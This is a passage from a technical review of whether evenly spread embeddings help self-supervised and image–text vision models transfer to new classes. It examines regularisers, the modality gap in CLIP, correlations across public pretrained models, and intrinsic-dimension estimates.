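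To see how much uniformity matters, Trosten and colleagues varied α on tiered-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, with five examples per class. As weight moved from uniformity to similarity, accuracy rose sharply while uniformity still had most of the weight, then dropped sharply once the weight on similarity passed a certain point. The best settings favoured uniformity. The sweeps of self-supervised encoders showed the same inverted U, but this experiment tested it on classes that were actually new.

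Spreading out the images of unseen classes while keeping neighbours together makes them easier to classify, which supports part of the claim quite well. The experiment doesn't address prediction from the training data, because the method needs the new images. The method also needs all the queries at once, which someone identifying one bird at a time wouldn't have. Every task contains the same number of images per class, which is probably the most favourable case for an even spread.

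### A Gaussian target in self-supervised training

More recent experiments impose spread while training without labels. *LeJEPA* gives a theoretical reason for its target, a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Suppose two sets of embeddings have the same total variance and the same information, but only one has equal variance in all directions. With a linear probe that penalizes large weights, the uneven set gives a more biased result on at least one task. Without the penalty, it gives noisier weights. Das and Chaudhari object that the first argument concerns the worst case over all tasks. Real tasks have structure, and uneven embeddings may suit them better.

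The transfer results are mixed. The table compares a vision transformer trained with the Gaussian term to I-JEPA, an earlier method that lacks the term, and to an improved version of I-JEPA. It gives each model's average accuracy over eight datasets, with features frozen.

| Labelled images per class | LeJEPA | I-JEPA | Improved I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 30.2% | 32.1% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 60.5% | 62.9% |
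| All | 79.5% | 78.5% | 80.7% |

The LeJEPA network had half as many parameters and a third as many passes through the data, so nearly equal scores are a respectable result. These differences also mean the comparison can't isolate the effect of spread. The LeJEPA network did better on textures, flowers and food, and worse on aircraft and pets when only a few labels were available.

The Gaussian term also may not reliably spread embeddings evenly. It projects each batch of embeddings onto random directions and penalises every projection that deviates from a bell curve. Das and Chaudhari optimised batches of 256 embeddings to score well on this test while confining them to 48 of 64 dimensions. Every batch passed, as did 90% of the batches confined to 32 dimensions. Trained LeJEPA embeddings also used far fewer directions than were available. A network trained with a spread term can therefore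 still produce unevenly spread embeddings, so the spread has to be measured rather than inferred from the regulariser.

The paper's own regulariser, PolarReg, constrains directions more strictly. It compares the cosines between all pairs of images in a batch with the cosines expected from an even spread on the sphere, and controls the lengths separately. A preliminary version does the same with ordinary penalty terms. The next table compares ViT-B networks after 100 passes through ImageNet. All figures are linear-probe accuracies, and the last column is the average over seven datasets other than ImageNet, including the two shown.

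| Regulariser | ImageNet | Cars | Pets | Mean of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA's Gaussian term | 72.1% | 55.3% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Preliminary PolarReg | 74.5% | 62.9% | 85.6% | 78.3% |
| PolarReg | 75.5% | 64.5% | 89.0% | 79.7% |

PolarReg has the best-matched transfer result among the newer methods. Accuracy on cars rose by 9.2 points, much more than on ImageNet, and most car models are not ImageNet classes. This would be expected if spread preserved details that are not needed for the training images alone. However, the probes used target labels, and PolarReg changes how lengths are handled and how many directions are used, as well as how even the spread is.

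Two further results limit the conclusion. Das and Chaudhari found that PolarReg performed about as well as most other methods on six datasets from more distant domains, such as galaxies and chest X-rays, and on dividing images into labelled regions. After 400 passes, PolarReg averaged 82.1% on the seven datasets, while DINO, an older method with no explicit spread term, averaged 84.3%. An even spread on the sphere may be one good way to avoid collapse, but it evidently isn't required for good transfer.

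### Different measures as training terms

Comparing several spread terms on the same base method shows whether the kind of spread matters. In *T-REGS*, Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues (2025) introduced a term based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the embeddings in a batch. Their loss rewards a longer tree, which pushes linked embeddings apart, while a second term keeps the vectors close to length one. They prove that when a batch has no more embeddings than dimensions, the tree on a sphere is longest when all embeddings are equally far from each other. With many more embeddings than dimensions, it is longest when they are spread evenly over the sphere.

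They compared it with L_uniform and with W₂, the distance to an even Gaussian that Fang and colleagues proposed. These are linear-probe accuracies on CIFAR-100, where the networks also did their pretraining:

| Base method | No extra term | L_uniform | W₂ | Tree length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 60.3% | 61.2% | 63.7% | – |
| BYOL | 63.7% | 62.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Barlow Twins | 68.2% | 68.4% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
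| Zero-CL | 68.5% | 68.4% | 68.5% | – |

Barlow Twins and Zero-CL already remove correlations between coordinates, and no extra term improved them by more than 0.3 points. That is within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.45 points for the tree-length term used without a base method. The other two methods gained more. W₂ clearly helped both, while L_uniform gave mixed results and lowered BYOL's accuracy by a point. W₂ and tree length are both sensitive to unused dimensions, which barely affect L_uniform. The gains therefore probably came from embeddings using more directions, not from covering the sphere more evenly as measured by L_uniform.

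BYOL's embeddings started out in a cone, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.3 between CIFAR-10 images. Adding the tree-length term moved the mean towards zero, as intended. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. On full ImageNet, it rose by 0.7 points for BYOL and 0.1 for Barlow Twins.

While searching for good weights, Mordacq and colleagues trained on ImageNet with different weights on tree length, which controls the pressure to spread, and a fixed weight of 10 on keeping augmentation pairs together. Among the runs that also had the same ratio between the other two weights, accuracy was 63.3% with a tree-length weight of 0.02, 66.1% with 0.2 and 64.9% with 0.5. A 25-fold change in this weight therefore moved accuracy by less than three points, and the middle value did best. How strictly the vectors were kept on the sphere mattered about as much, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 64.7%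 under exact normalisation and 66.8% when lengths could vary slightly.

One of their experiments measures retrieval, but not of unseen classes. They fine-tuned CLIP on Flickr30k, a set of photographs with captions, and applied the term to the image and text embeddings separately. Recall@1 rose from 81.2% to 83.2% when searching for captions and from 80.7% to 80.8% when searching for images.

### Removing the spread term

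The clearest ablation is in *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026). Most self-supervised methods spread the embeddings within each batch, which works badly when memory limits a batch to a few images. IConE instead stores one learned point, called an anchor, for every training image. One loss term pushes all the anchors apart, a second pulls each image's embedding towards its anchor, and a third pulls the embeddings of altered copies of an image together, so no term pushes the embeddings apart directly.

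To separate the effects of the three terms, Almpanakis and Kreshuk dropped one at a time. They used a small network that maps 1,750 artificial points, in five overlapping clusters, onto a circle. Alignment here is between points in the same cluster, and accuracy is based on the five nearest labelled neighbours.

| Version | Accuracy | L_uniform | Same-class L_align |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 87.9% | −1.39 | 0.28 |
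| No spreading of anchors | 57.4% | −1.00 | 0.23 |
| Altered copies not pulled together | 72.3% | −1.38 | 0.60 |
| Embeddings not tied to anchors | 39.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing the spread term lowered accuracy by 30 points even though alignment improved slightly, so worse alignment can't be the cause. This is direct evidence that spread affects accuracy. But removing the term for altered copies also lowered accuracy, by more than 15 points, while L_uniform barely changed, so L_uniform would not have predicted this drop. The experiment also uses only two dimensions and tests new points from the five training clusters, so it doesn't measure transfer to unseen classes.

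On medical images, IConE outperformed other methods most when batches were too small for them to estimate spread. With four 3D scans per batch, its nearest-neighbour accuracy averaged 63.6% over six datasets, compared with 55.8% for DINO, the next best. With 64 per batch, its lead over the best alternative shrank to 3.4 points. Replacing the anchor term with LeJEPA's Gaussian term, or with one based on variances and covariances, changed probe accuracy by at most about three points in the larger batches of scans. The spread term's coverage of the whole dataset probably mattered most.

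### Harm from an even spread on unbalanced data

All of these methods favour solutions in which no region of the sphere is crowded, which can be a mistake if the data are unevenly distributed. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proved that the popular losses VICReg, SwAV and MSN behave like K-means, a clustering method that works best when clusters are about equally large. They proved the same for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, under extra assumptions.

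Suppose a batch contains 1,000 photographs of sparrows and 20 of penguins. Separating the two species does little to reduce a loss that favors equal groups. Splitting the sparrows in half reduces it more, for example by whether the background is sky or foliage. The network then learns to represent backgrounds and may lose the difference between species, which is what a user cares about.

To test this, Assran and colleagues trained on ImageNet with two ways of filling a batch. One drew equally from 960 classes, and the other drew from eight for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg, with new classes for each batch. Every photograph was equally likely to appear under both schemes, so only the mixture within batches differed. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first scheme to the second.

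| Method | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −10.2 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −13.2 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −12.0 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | +2.5 |

The first three methods include a term that spreads embeddings or clusters within the batch, and each lost 8 to 18 points. The last two have no such term and hardly changed. The most relevant column is iNaturalist 2018, which contains photographs of plant and animal species, because many of those species aren't ImageNet classes. On two tasks that require judging distance, the first three methods changed by less than two points, which suggests that they lost information about the kind of object but kept simpler visual information.

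Batches of two classes are an extreme case, and they make it hard to tell whether an even spread is the wrong target for unbalanced data or the right target applied to unrepresentative samples. There is some evidence for each explanation. Assran and colleagues extended MSN so that it could favour clusters of very unequal size, and this improved transfer after pretraining on iNaturalist, where a few species account for many of the photographs. Almpanakis and Kreshuk kept an even target but applied it to the anchors of the whole dataset. When they removed most images of half the classes, their method, IConE, still had the highest accuracy, particularly on the rare classes.

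Class imbalance affects the measurement of uniformity as well as training. Suppose a network places different bird species at right angles and gives members of the same species an average cosine of 0.5. On photographs of 100 equally common species, its L_uniform would be about −3.9. If one species made up 90% of the photographs, the same network would score about −2.2, although it would separate the species just as well. A second network that scattered photographs of the common species at random would get a better score despite being worse at retrieval. Anyone measuring L_uniform on unlabelled photographs of new birds therefore needs to know roughly how common each species is.

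## Models that match images with text

Image–text models such as CLIP embed photographs and captions on the same sphere, so they can classify a photograph of a bird given only the names of the candidate species. If the training data contained none of those species, this directly tests transfer to unseen classes. CLIP does well on such tasks even though its embeddings are far from evenly spread. In several experiments, adding training terms that spread the embeddings more evenly has raised accuracy, but those terms always changed something else as well.

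### Training on image–caption pairs

CLIP labels each photograph with the class name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's embedding. Its training uses the contrastive loss in both directions. Each image in a batch has its own caption as the positive and all the other captions as negatives, and each caption is compared with the images in the same way. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that this loss pushes images away only from captions and never directly pushes two images or two captions apart.

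In models that match images with text, one can compute uniformity (L_uniform) on the images, on the texts, on pairs of one image and one text, or on all the images and texts pooled together. Alignment is the distance between an image and its own caption or class name.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the sphere, which they called the modality gap. Both regions are narrow. In a sample of 5,000 captioned photographs, the average cosine was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, where an even spread would give about 0. The regions' centres were 0.82 apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) notes that models of this type still often have a pronounced gap.

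Liang and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to both the starting weights and the loss. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone (the average cosine for an untrained ResNet was 0.99), and different random weights give different cones, so the two encoders start out apart. To see whether training would close the gap, they trained one model from an ordinary start, with a gap of 1.19, and another after rotating its text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which left a gap of 0.04. After training, the gaps were 1.30 and 0.75, so the loss had opened a large gap in the second model, at least at CLIP's very low temperature of 0.01. At high temperatures, fine-tuning CLIP mostly closed the gap.

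Later work disagrees about the main cause. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, used identical images as pairs and removed the initial gap. After training, a linear classifier could still perfectly separate the two encoders' embeddings. They conclude that the loss itself creates the gap. Schrodi and colleagues mainly blame captions that leave out most of what is in the picture. They trained small models on artificial images of digits with five attributes, such as colour and thickness. The gap shrank as the captions mentioned more attributes, and when the captions were complete, training closed even a large initial gap. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the centres of the two encoders' embeddings ended up only 0.06 apart in the experiment with identical images.

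### Why a gap need not hurt

A small example shows how a model can classify well with such uneven embeddings. Suppose every image embedding is (0.6, 0.4, 0.69u) and every text embedding is (0.6, −0.4, 0.69v), where u and v are vectors of length one that represent the content. The first two numbers are the same for all images and for all texts. The centres are then 0.8 apart, and two unrelated images have a cosine of 0.52, both close to the values for CLIP. The cosine between an image and a text is

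0.36 − 0.16 + 0.48 × (u·v) = 0.20 + 0.48 × (u·v).

For one photograph of a sparrow, the scores might be:

| Name | Match in content, u·v | Cosine between embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Finch | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Penguin | −0.1 | 0.15 |

The offset adds 0.20 to every score, and the shorter content part shrinks all differences by the same factor, so the names stay in the same order. Photographs in an image-to-image search also stay in the same order, since their cosines are 0.52 + 0.48 × (u·u′). Only a search that mixes photographs and texts would rank results incorrectly, because an unrelated photograph (0.52) would score higher than the correct name (0.44).

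The offsets do, however, change L_uniform a lot. If the content is spread evenly over the other 126 of 128 dimensions, L_uniform is about −1.9 for the images and −2.35 for images and texts pooled in equal numbers, whereas it would be −3.94 without the offsets. The model therefore scores far worse than the network with 100 collapsed bird species (−3.57), even though it ranks names exactly as well as a model without the offsets. Anyone comparing image–text models by L_uniform should probably subtract each modality's mean and rescale first. A constant offset doesn't affect intrinsic dimension, and in the survey by Mordacq and colleagues, image–text models followed the same trend as image-only ones.

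### Closing the gap after training

Real offsets are not perfectly constant, so moving the two regions closer together can change the ranking. Liang and colleagues tried this by shifting CLIP's image embeddings along the line between the two centres and its text embeddings the opposite way, then rescaling the embeddings to length one. They used shifts of different sizes, some of which widened the gap.

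| Task | Accuracy, original gap | Accuracy, best shift | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 90.8% | Larger |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 67.4% | Smaller |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.1% | 56.5% | Smaller |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.9% | 54.0% | Larger |
| HatefulMemes | 58.0% | 58.1% | Larger |

The table gives the best result for each task, and trying many shifts would produce small gains by chance. Neither direction was consistently better.

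Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, explain why large shifts do damage. Let g be the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. Moving an image x to x − αg and a name t to t + αg changes their dot product by

α(x·g) − α(g·t) − α²|g|².

For a given image, only g·t differs between names. In the sparrow example it is −0.32 for every name, so the shift leaves the ranking unchanged. In CLIP, g·t varies between names, and the names furthest from the images gain the most from the shift. Across ten datasets, accuracy rose slightly under small shifts that narrowed the gap, then fell under larger ones. With the worst shift for each dataset, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong, and on average five names per dataset received 67% of them. These names act much like hubs in a nearest-neighbour search. Subtracting each name's estimated advantage recovered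 part of the lost accuracy in most cases.

In the same experiment, Sato and colleagues pooled the images with their correct class names and measured the uniformity of the whole set. As they varied the shift, a more even spread went with higher accuracy (Spearman correlation of −0.92 within datasets). However, all the points for a dataset come from one model under 21 different shifts, and accuracy and uniformity both peaked at a small shift, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The correlation also reversed on the satellite images when they described each class with a more generic phrase. The result might help someone choose a shift, but it can't show whether uniformity would rank different models correctly.

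Comparisons between models are less clear. Among the 98 public models that Schrodi and colleagues tested, those with a larger gap tended to perform slightly better, probably because other factors, such as model size, matter more. They also calculated ten correlations among models with the same training data, across five training sets and two tasks. By their preferred measure of the gap, models with a smaller gap did better in seven of the ten. Only three of the ten correlations were statistically significant, and in one of those, models with a larger gap did better.

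They also found that two dimensions were enough to separate images from texts perfectly. Zeroing the dimensions that contribute most to the gap closed it but lowered accuracy. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) likewise cites earlier experiments in which narrowing the gap after training sometimes made results worse.

### Spread terms in image–text training

Unlike a shift, training can also rearrange the content of the embeddings. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the captioned photographs of MSCOCO, once with its usual loss and once with three extra terms: L_uniform within each modality, a version of L_uniform between images and captions that don't match, and L_align. On held-out MSCOCO photographs and captions, the model trained with the usual loss had an L_uniform within modalities of −2.02, an L_align of 0.82 and a distance between centres of 0.66.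 With the extra terms, these values were −3.76, 0.69 and 0.14. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on five other datasets.

| Dataset | Usual loss | With uniformity and alignment terms |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32% | 35% |
| ImageNet | 13% | 15% |
| Textures (DTD) | 10% | 9% |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 42% | 49% |

The average rose by about two points, mostly because of Caltech101. Accuracy was low throughout because the researchers had replaced CLIP's last layer with a smaller one that started from random weights. The gains therefore came from a model that was partly relearning its task, and they may not carry over to an intact one. Retrieval didn't improve. The nearest caption was the right one for 28% of held-out MSCOCO photographs with the usual loss, and for 26% with the alignment and within-modality terms alone, although both alignment and uniformity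 were much better. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that some other property of the embeddings may matter more for this task.

In *Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Yamaguchi, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained the existing CLIP model for one extra pass through a small set of captioned photographs. Every version in the table except the original CLIP includes a loss that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's.

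| Version | Mean zero-shot accuracy, 12 datasets | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 52.7% | 49.4% |
| Extra training without an alignment term | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| Each image pulled directly towards its caption | 45.6% | 34.2% |
| Image and caption both pulled towards a shared random vector | 54.7% | 52.7% |

The direct pull reduced accuracy by more than seven points, which the researchers attribute to lost uniformity. This fits the earlier experiments in which training on alignment alone did harm. They report that their own method, CLIP-Refine, which uses random vectors, narrowed the gap and made the embeddings more uniform. How it does this is less clear. If embeddings have length one and each random vector is drawn afresh from a distribution centred on zero, the pulls cancel out on average, so the term may work partly by adding noise.

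In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2024) trained three models from scratch on about 12 million captioned images. The first was an ordinary CLIP. The second shared most of its weights between the image and text encoders. The third, AlignCLIP, did the same and also pushed image embeddings apart, less strongly when their captions were similar.

| | CLIP | Shared weights | AlignCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
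| Cosine between image and correct name, CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 61.5% | 56.9% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 26.4% | 36.5% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 31.4% | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| Accuracy, flowers | 18.0% | 18.2% | 18.8% |
| Accuracy, cars | 11.6% | 10.7% | 11.8% |

In AlignCLIP, sharing weights brought images and names closer together but lowered accuracy on three of the five datasets. Also pushing images apart raised accuracy on all five, so the gain seems to have come from spreading the images out. However, AlignCLIP used a separate pretrained language model to judge which captions were similar, and this extra information could explain some of the gain. The improvement was also smallest on cars and flowers, where one would expect preserving detail to help most.

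*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) describes a loss that closes the gap between the two modalities and spreads the embeddings of both over the whole sphere. The paper evaluates the loss partly by how well the embeddings form clusters.

### Zero-shot video classification

The models above learned from large collections of captions, which probably mention most of the test classes. Pu, Zhao and Zheng (2022), in *Alignment-Uniformity aware Representation Learning for Zero-shot Video Classification*, ran a stricter test. They trained on Kinetics-700, a collection of videos of 700 human actions, and tested on UCF101, which has 101 actions, and HMDB51, which has 51. Before training, they removed every Kinetics action whose name was too similar to one in the test sets, which left 662. The filter compares only the names' word vectors and removes only near matches, so closely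 related actions may remain in the training data.

Their loss has three parts:

- **Seen classes.** A contrastive loss pulls each video towards the name of its action and pushes it away from the names of the other 661.
- **Class centres.** A classification loss learns a central point for the videos of each action.
- **Synthetic classes.** The method draws a random set of weights and uses it to mix the 662 class centres into one new point, then mixes the 662 names with the same weights. The two results serve as the video and the name of an invented class. Training uses 662 such classes, with the same contrastive loss.

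In the main experiments, all the weights lie between 0 and 1, so the synthetic classes only interpolate between the real ones under the paper's definition. The paper, however, describes them as both interpolating and extrapolating.

Pu and colleagues measure alignment as 1 minus the cosine between a video and its action's name, averaged over videos. They call this closeness, and lower values mean better alignment. They measure uniformity as 1 minus the cosine between each class centre and the nearest other centre, averaged over classes. They call this dispersion, and higher values mean more spread. They define both on training videos of seen classes and report neither for unseen classes, so the comparison tests prediction in the useful direction, from seen classes to unseen ones.

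| Version | Closeness, seen classes | Dispersion, seen classes | Accuracy, UCF101 | Accuracy, HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, alignment only | 0.30 | 0.09 | 35.1% | 21.3% |
| Contrastive loss instead | 0.45 | 0.29 | 40.3% | 24.2% |
| Video and name embeddings trained together | 0.30 | 0.29 | 43.2% | 26.2% |
| Full method | 0.29 | 0.32 | 44.4% | 27.4% |
| Full method without the class generator | 0.33 | 0.32 | 43.7% | 25.8% |

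Switching to the contrastive loss made alignment worse but more than tripled dispersion, and accuracy on unseen actions in UCF101 rose by 5.2 points. Training both kinds of embedding together then improved alignment without changing dispersion, and accuracy rose by another 2.9 points. These two steps fit the original claim unusually well because each improved only one of the two measures.

Across the five versions, the Spearman correlation between dispersion and accuracy is 0.95 on UCF101 and 0.74 on HMDB51, and between closeness and accuracy it is −0.41 and −0.56. Five related versions are far too few to establish a general rule, and every step changed the training method as well as the geometry. On an easier version of the test, which uses 50 or 25 randomly chosen classes at a time, accuracy rose from the earlier method's 43.0% to 55.1% on UCF101 and from 27.0% to 34.3% on HMDB51. The paper's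 headline gains of 28.1% and 27.0% are these same increases expressed as relative improvements.

Dispersion measures only the distances between class centres, so a network that collapsed all the videos of each action to a single point could still get an excellent score. The experiment therefore supports spreading the classes apart but doesn't test whether variation within them helps with new actions. Pu and colleagues suggest spreading out the videos within each class as a next step.

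## Comparisons across public pretrained models

Most of the correlations so far come from networks that one group trained under similar conditions. Models in public repositories are harder to compare because they differ in architecture, size, training data and loss. In the largest survey of such models, more evenly spread embeddings correlated with higher accuracy among self-supervised models, but among supervised models only when the test relied directly on distances between embeddings.

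### 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues collected 260 vision networks, of which 209 were trained with supervision, 32 with self-supervision and 19 with both. For each network and dataset they computed several label-free measures and two accuracies, one from a linear classifier and one from the nearest labelled neighbour.

Self-Cluster is the closest of their measures to uniformity. It is 0 for an even spread and 1 for total collapse, so a negative correlation with accuracy supports the claim. The table gives Spearman correlations, with brackets around those that are not statistically significant.

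| Dataset | All, linear | All, nearest neighbour | Self-supervised, linear | Self-supervised, nearest neighbour | Supervised, linear | Supervised, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | (−0.18) | −0.53 | −0.81 | −0.93 | (−0.03) | −0.45 |
| ImageNet | (−0.09) | −0.44 | −0.73 | −0.92 | (−0.11) | −0.46 |
| Food-101 | −0.30 | −0.58 | −0.91 | −0.92 | (−0.12) | −0.50 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.26 | −0.55 | −0.89 | −0.93 | (−0.02) | −0.40 |
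| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.27 | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.89 | (−0.15) | −0.52 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | (0.09) | −0.36 | (−0.25) | −0.70 | (0.09) | −0.40 |

With the linear classifier, Self-Cluster was a strong predictor for self-supervised models on five datasets but had no predictive value for supervised ones. (The paper reports six datasets in its discussion, but its table shows no significant correlation on EuroSAT.) Arputharaj and colleagues attribute the difference to the training losses. Many self-supervised losses push embeddings apart to avoid collapse, while ordinary supervised training is not designed to do this and may instead pack each class tightly.

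With nearest neighbours, however, the correlation was significant for supervised models too, on all six datasets and four additional ones. The losses therefore can't be the whole explanation. Crowding probably harms a nearest-neighbour search more than a fitted classifier, which can compensate for it. *Predict and Reconstruct* had predicted this contrast for language models.

Arputharaj and colleagues treat the stronger result as partly an artefact, because Self-Cluster and the nearest-neighbour test both depend on pairwise similarities. They use the linear classifier for the rest of their analysis, which is reasonable for judging how much information an embedding contains. But the nearest-neighbour column is more relevant to retrieval, which depends on the same similarities.

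The linear classifier, a least-squares fit with a very small penalty on large weights, also introduces artefacts. The condition number, which is the largest singular value of the embeddings divided by the smallest, had a correlation of 0.33 with linear accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 0.04 with nearest-neighbour accuracy. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that it mostly reflects how the solver behaves. On DTD, a texture dataset, the correlation between Self-Cluster and accuracy among ResNets was 0.63 with the linear classifier and −0.66 with nearest neighbours. Overfitting is a likely cause of the disagreement, because the standard DTD training split has 1,880 images, slightly fewer than the 2,048 dimensions of a typical ResNet embedding.

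The self-supervised result is impressive, but it rests on few independent models. Most of the self-supervised models in the published list belong to the DINO and VICReg families, and the base and large versions of DINOv2 each appear twice, from two repositories. At least three networks listed as self-supervised were fine-tuned on ImageNet at the end of training. The statistical tests resample groups of related models, which accounts for some of this overlap but doesn't make the set of models more varied.

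The survey's second measure of this kind, diffusion spectral entropy, does not provide independent support either. At the setting Arputharaj and colleagues used, it depends on the same matrix of cosines as Self-Cluster, and the correlation between the two was about −0.999.

### How pooling hides or creates a correlation

Suppose one laboratory's three networks have L_uniform values of −1.0, −1.2 and −1.4 and accuracies of 62%, 61% and 60%. Another's have values of −3.0, −3.2 and −3.4 and accuracies of 82%, 81% and 80%. Within each laboratory, accuracy falls as the embeddings become more evenly spread. But the Spearman correlation between L_uniform and accuracy across all six networks is −0.54, because the second laboratory's networks are both more evenly spread and more accurate. The pooled correlation therefore looks like support for the claim that more uniform embeddings transfer better.

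The reverse can also happen. If the first laboratory's accuracies were 80%, 81% and 82% and the second's were 60%, 61% and 62%, the more even of any two networks from the same laboratory would be the more accurate one, but the pooled correlation would be 0.54, which would look like evidence against the claim.

The table splits the survey by architecture to show how much the groups differ. Each cell gives the correlation of Self-Cluster with linear accuracy, then with nearest-neighbour accuracy. Brackets again mark non-significant results.

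| Dataset | ConvNeXt | RegNet | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | (0.13), (0.05) | −0.33, −0.59 | −0.76, −0.70 | (−0.14), −0.89 |
| ImageNet | 0.54, 0.47 | −0.57, −0.50 | −0.57, −0.53 | (0.19), −0.84 |
| Food-101 | −0.31, −0.37 | (−0.27), −0.37 | −0.62, −0.69 | (−0.27), −0.91 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.62, −0.63 | (−0.10), (0.03) | −0.51, −0.57 | (−0.30), −0.93 |
| Places-365 | (−0.09), (−0.16) | −0.28, −0.38 | −0.70, −0.71 | (−0.19), −0.91 |
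| EuroSAT | (0.02), (−0.18) | (0.18), 0.30 | (−0.39), −0.37 | (−0.08), −0.94 |

Among ResNets, more uniform embeddings go with higher accuracy on nearly every dataset with either test. But among ConvNeXts, a newer convolutional design, the networks with more crowded embeddings were more accurate on ImageNet. So a uniformity rule that works for choosing among ResNets could select the wrong ConvNeXt.

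Vision transformers show the largest gap between the two tests. Many of the supervised ones had Self-Cluster values near 1, meaning their embeddings were almost parallel, while the self-supervised ones were near 0. Part of this difference may come from how the embeddings were extracted. Arputharaj and colleagues describe using the class token, an extra output that summarises the image. The names of many supervised transformers in their list indicate that they average over image patches instead, and such models often have no class token. If the researchers took the first output anyway, they may have measured a part of the network that the model's own classifier never used. The very high correlations for transformers would then be weak evidence about properly extracted embeddings.

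Across all the models, the correlation between RankMe, the effective number of directions in the embeddings, and linear accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.46. Within single architectures, it was significant in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset, and reached 0.94. These results seem at first to show that pooling architectures hides the correlation.

Embedding size probably explains much of this. RankMe can't exceed the number of dimensions, and the larger networks in a family often have both wider embeddings and higher accuracy. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of dimensions, only one of the 24 correlations remained significantly positive, and several became significantly negative. They also grouped the models into four bands by embedding size, without separating architectures. Only three of the resulting 24 correlations were significantly positive, all in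 the band with the largest embeddings. Within an architecture, RankMe may therefore mostly reflect network size, which users can already find in a model's description.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension was the measure most consistently associated with accuracy across the whole survey, with lower values corresponding to higher accuracy. It is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the surface where the embeddings lie. A helix, for example, winds through three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the curve is enough to locate any point.

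Arputharaj and colleagues estimated it from the distances to each embedding's first and second nearest neighbours. In many dimensions there is much more room slightly further out, so the second neighbour is usually only a little further away than the first. If r is the second distance divided by the first, then for intrinsic dimension k

probability that r exceeds x = x^(−k), which gives the estimate k = N / (log r₁ + … + log r_N).

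The median ratio is 1.41 on a two-dimensional surface and 1.07 on a ten-dimensional one. The formula assumes that the points are randomly placed with locally uniform density. If they are evenly spaced along a helix, each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate grows without limit. This could be a problem for networks whose training pushes neighbours apart.

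In *IDEST*, Mordacq and colleagues estimate the dimension k of a set of embeddings from the minimum spanning tree that connects them. The tree's length grows roughly in proportion to n^((k − 1)/k), where n is the number of points. Adding points therefore barely lengthens the tree on a curve, while quadrupling them on a two-dimensional surface roughly doubles its length. The method measures this length on increasingly large random samples, up to 50,000 embeddings, and finds the slope m of log length against log n. The estimate is k = 1/(1 − m). At higher dimensions it becomes sensitive to small errors in the slope, since a slope of 0.95 gives 20 and a slope of 0.96 gives 25.

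Mordacq and colleagues applied the method to 33 public models from 14 training methods, including DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3, VICReg and CLIP. Intrinsic dimension had a Spearman correlation of −0.74 with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.49 for RankMe. Neither L_uniform nor W₂, the distance to an even Gaussian, tracked accuracy consistently, though they say both retain some predictive signal. The comparison may have disadvantaged L_uniform because the set mixes transformers with ResNets, whose standard outputs are never negative. Image–text models broadly followed the trend for intrinsic dimension but deviated from it most.

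Intrinsic dimension measured on ImageNet alone also correlated strongly with linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two large image datasets of plant and animal species. This is closer to a real test of prediction than measuring dimension and accuracy on the same images.

### High spread with low intrinsic dimension

These results seem to conflict with the original claim. A perfectly even spread over the sphere in 128 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 127, the highest possible, yet good models tend to have low values. But a set of embeddings can use every direction and still have few degrees of freedom. For an angle θ, take the point

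( cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 64θ, sin 64θ ) / 8.

Every such point has length one in 128 dimensions. As θ goes around the circle, all 128 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so W₂ and RankMe take their best possible values, 0 and 128. L_uniform is about −3.76, fairly close to its minimum of −3.94. But θ alone specifies the point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

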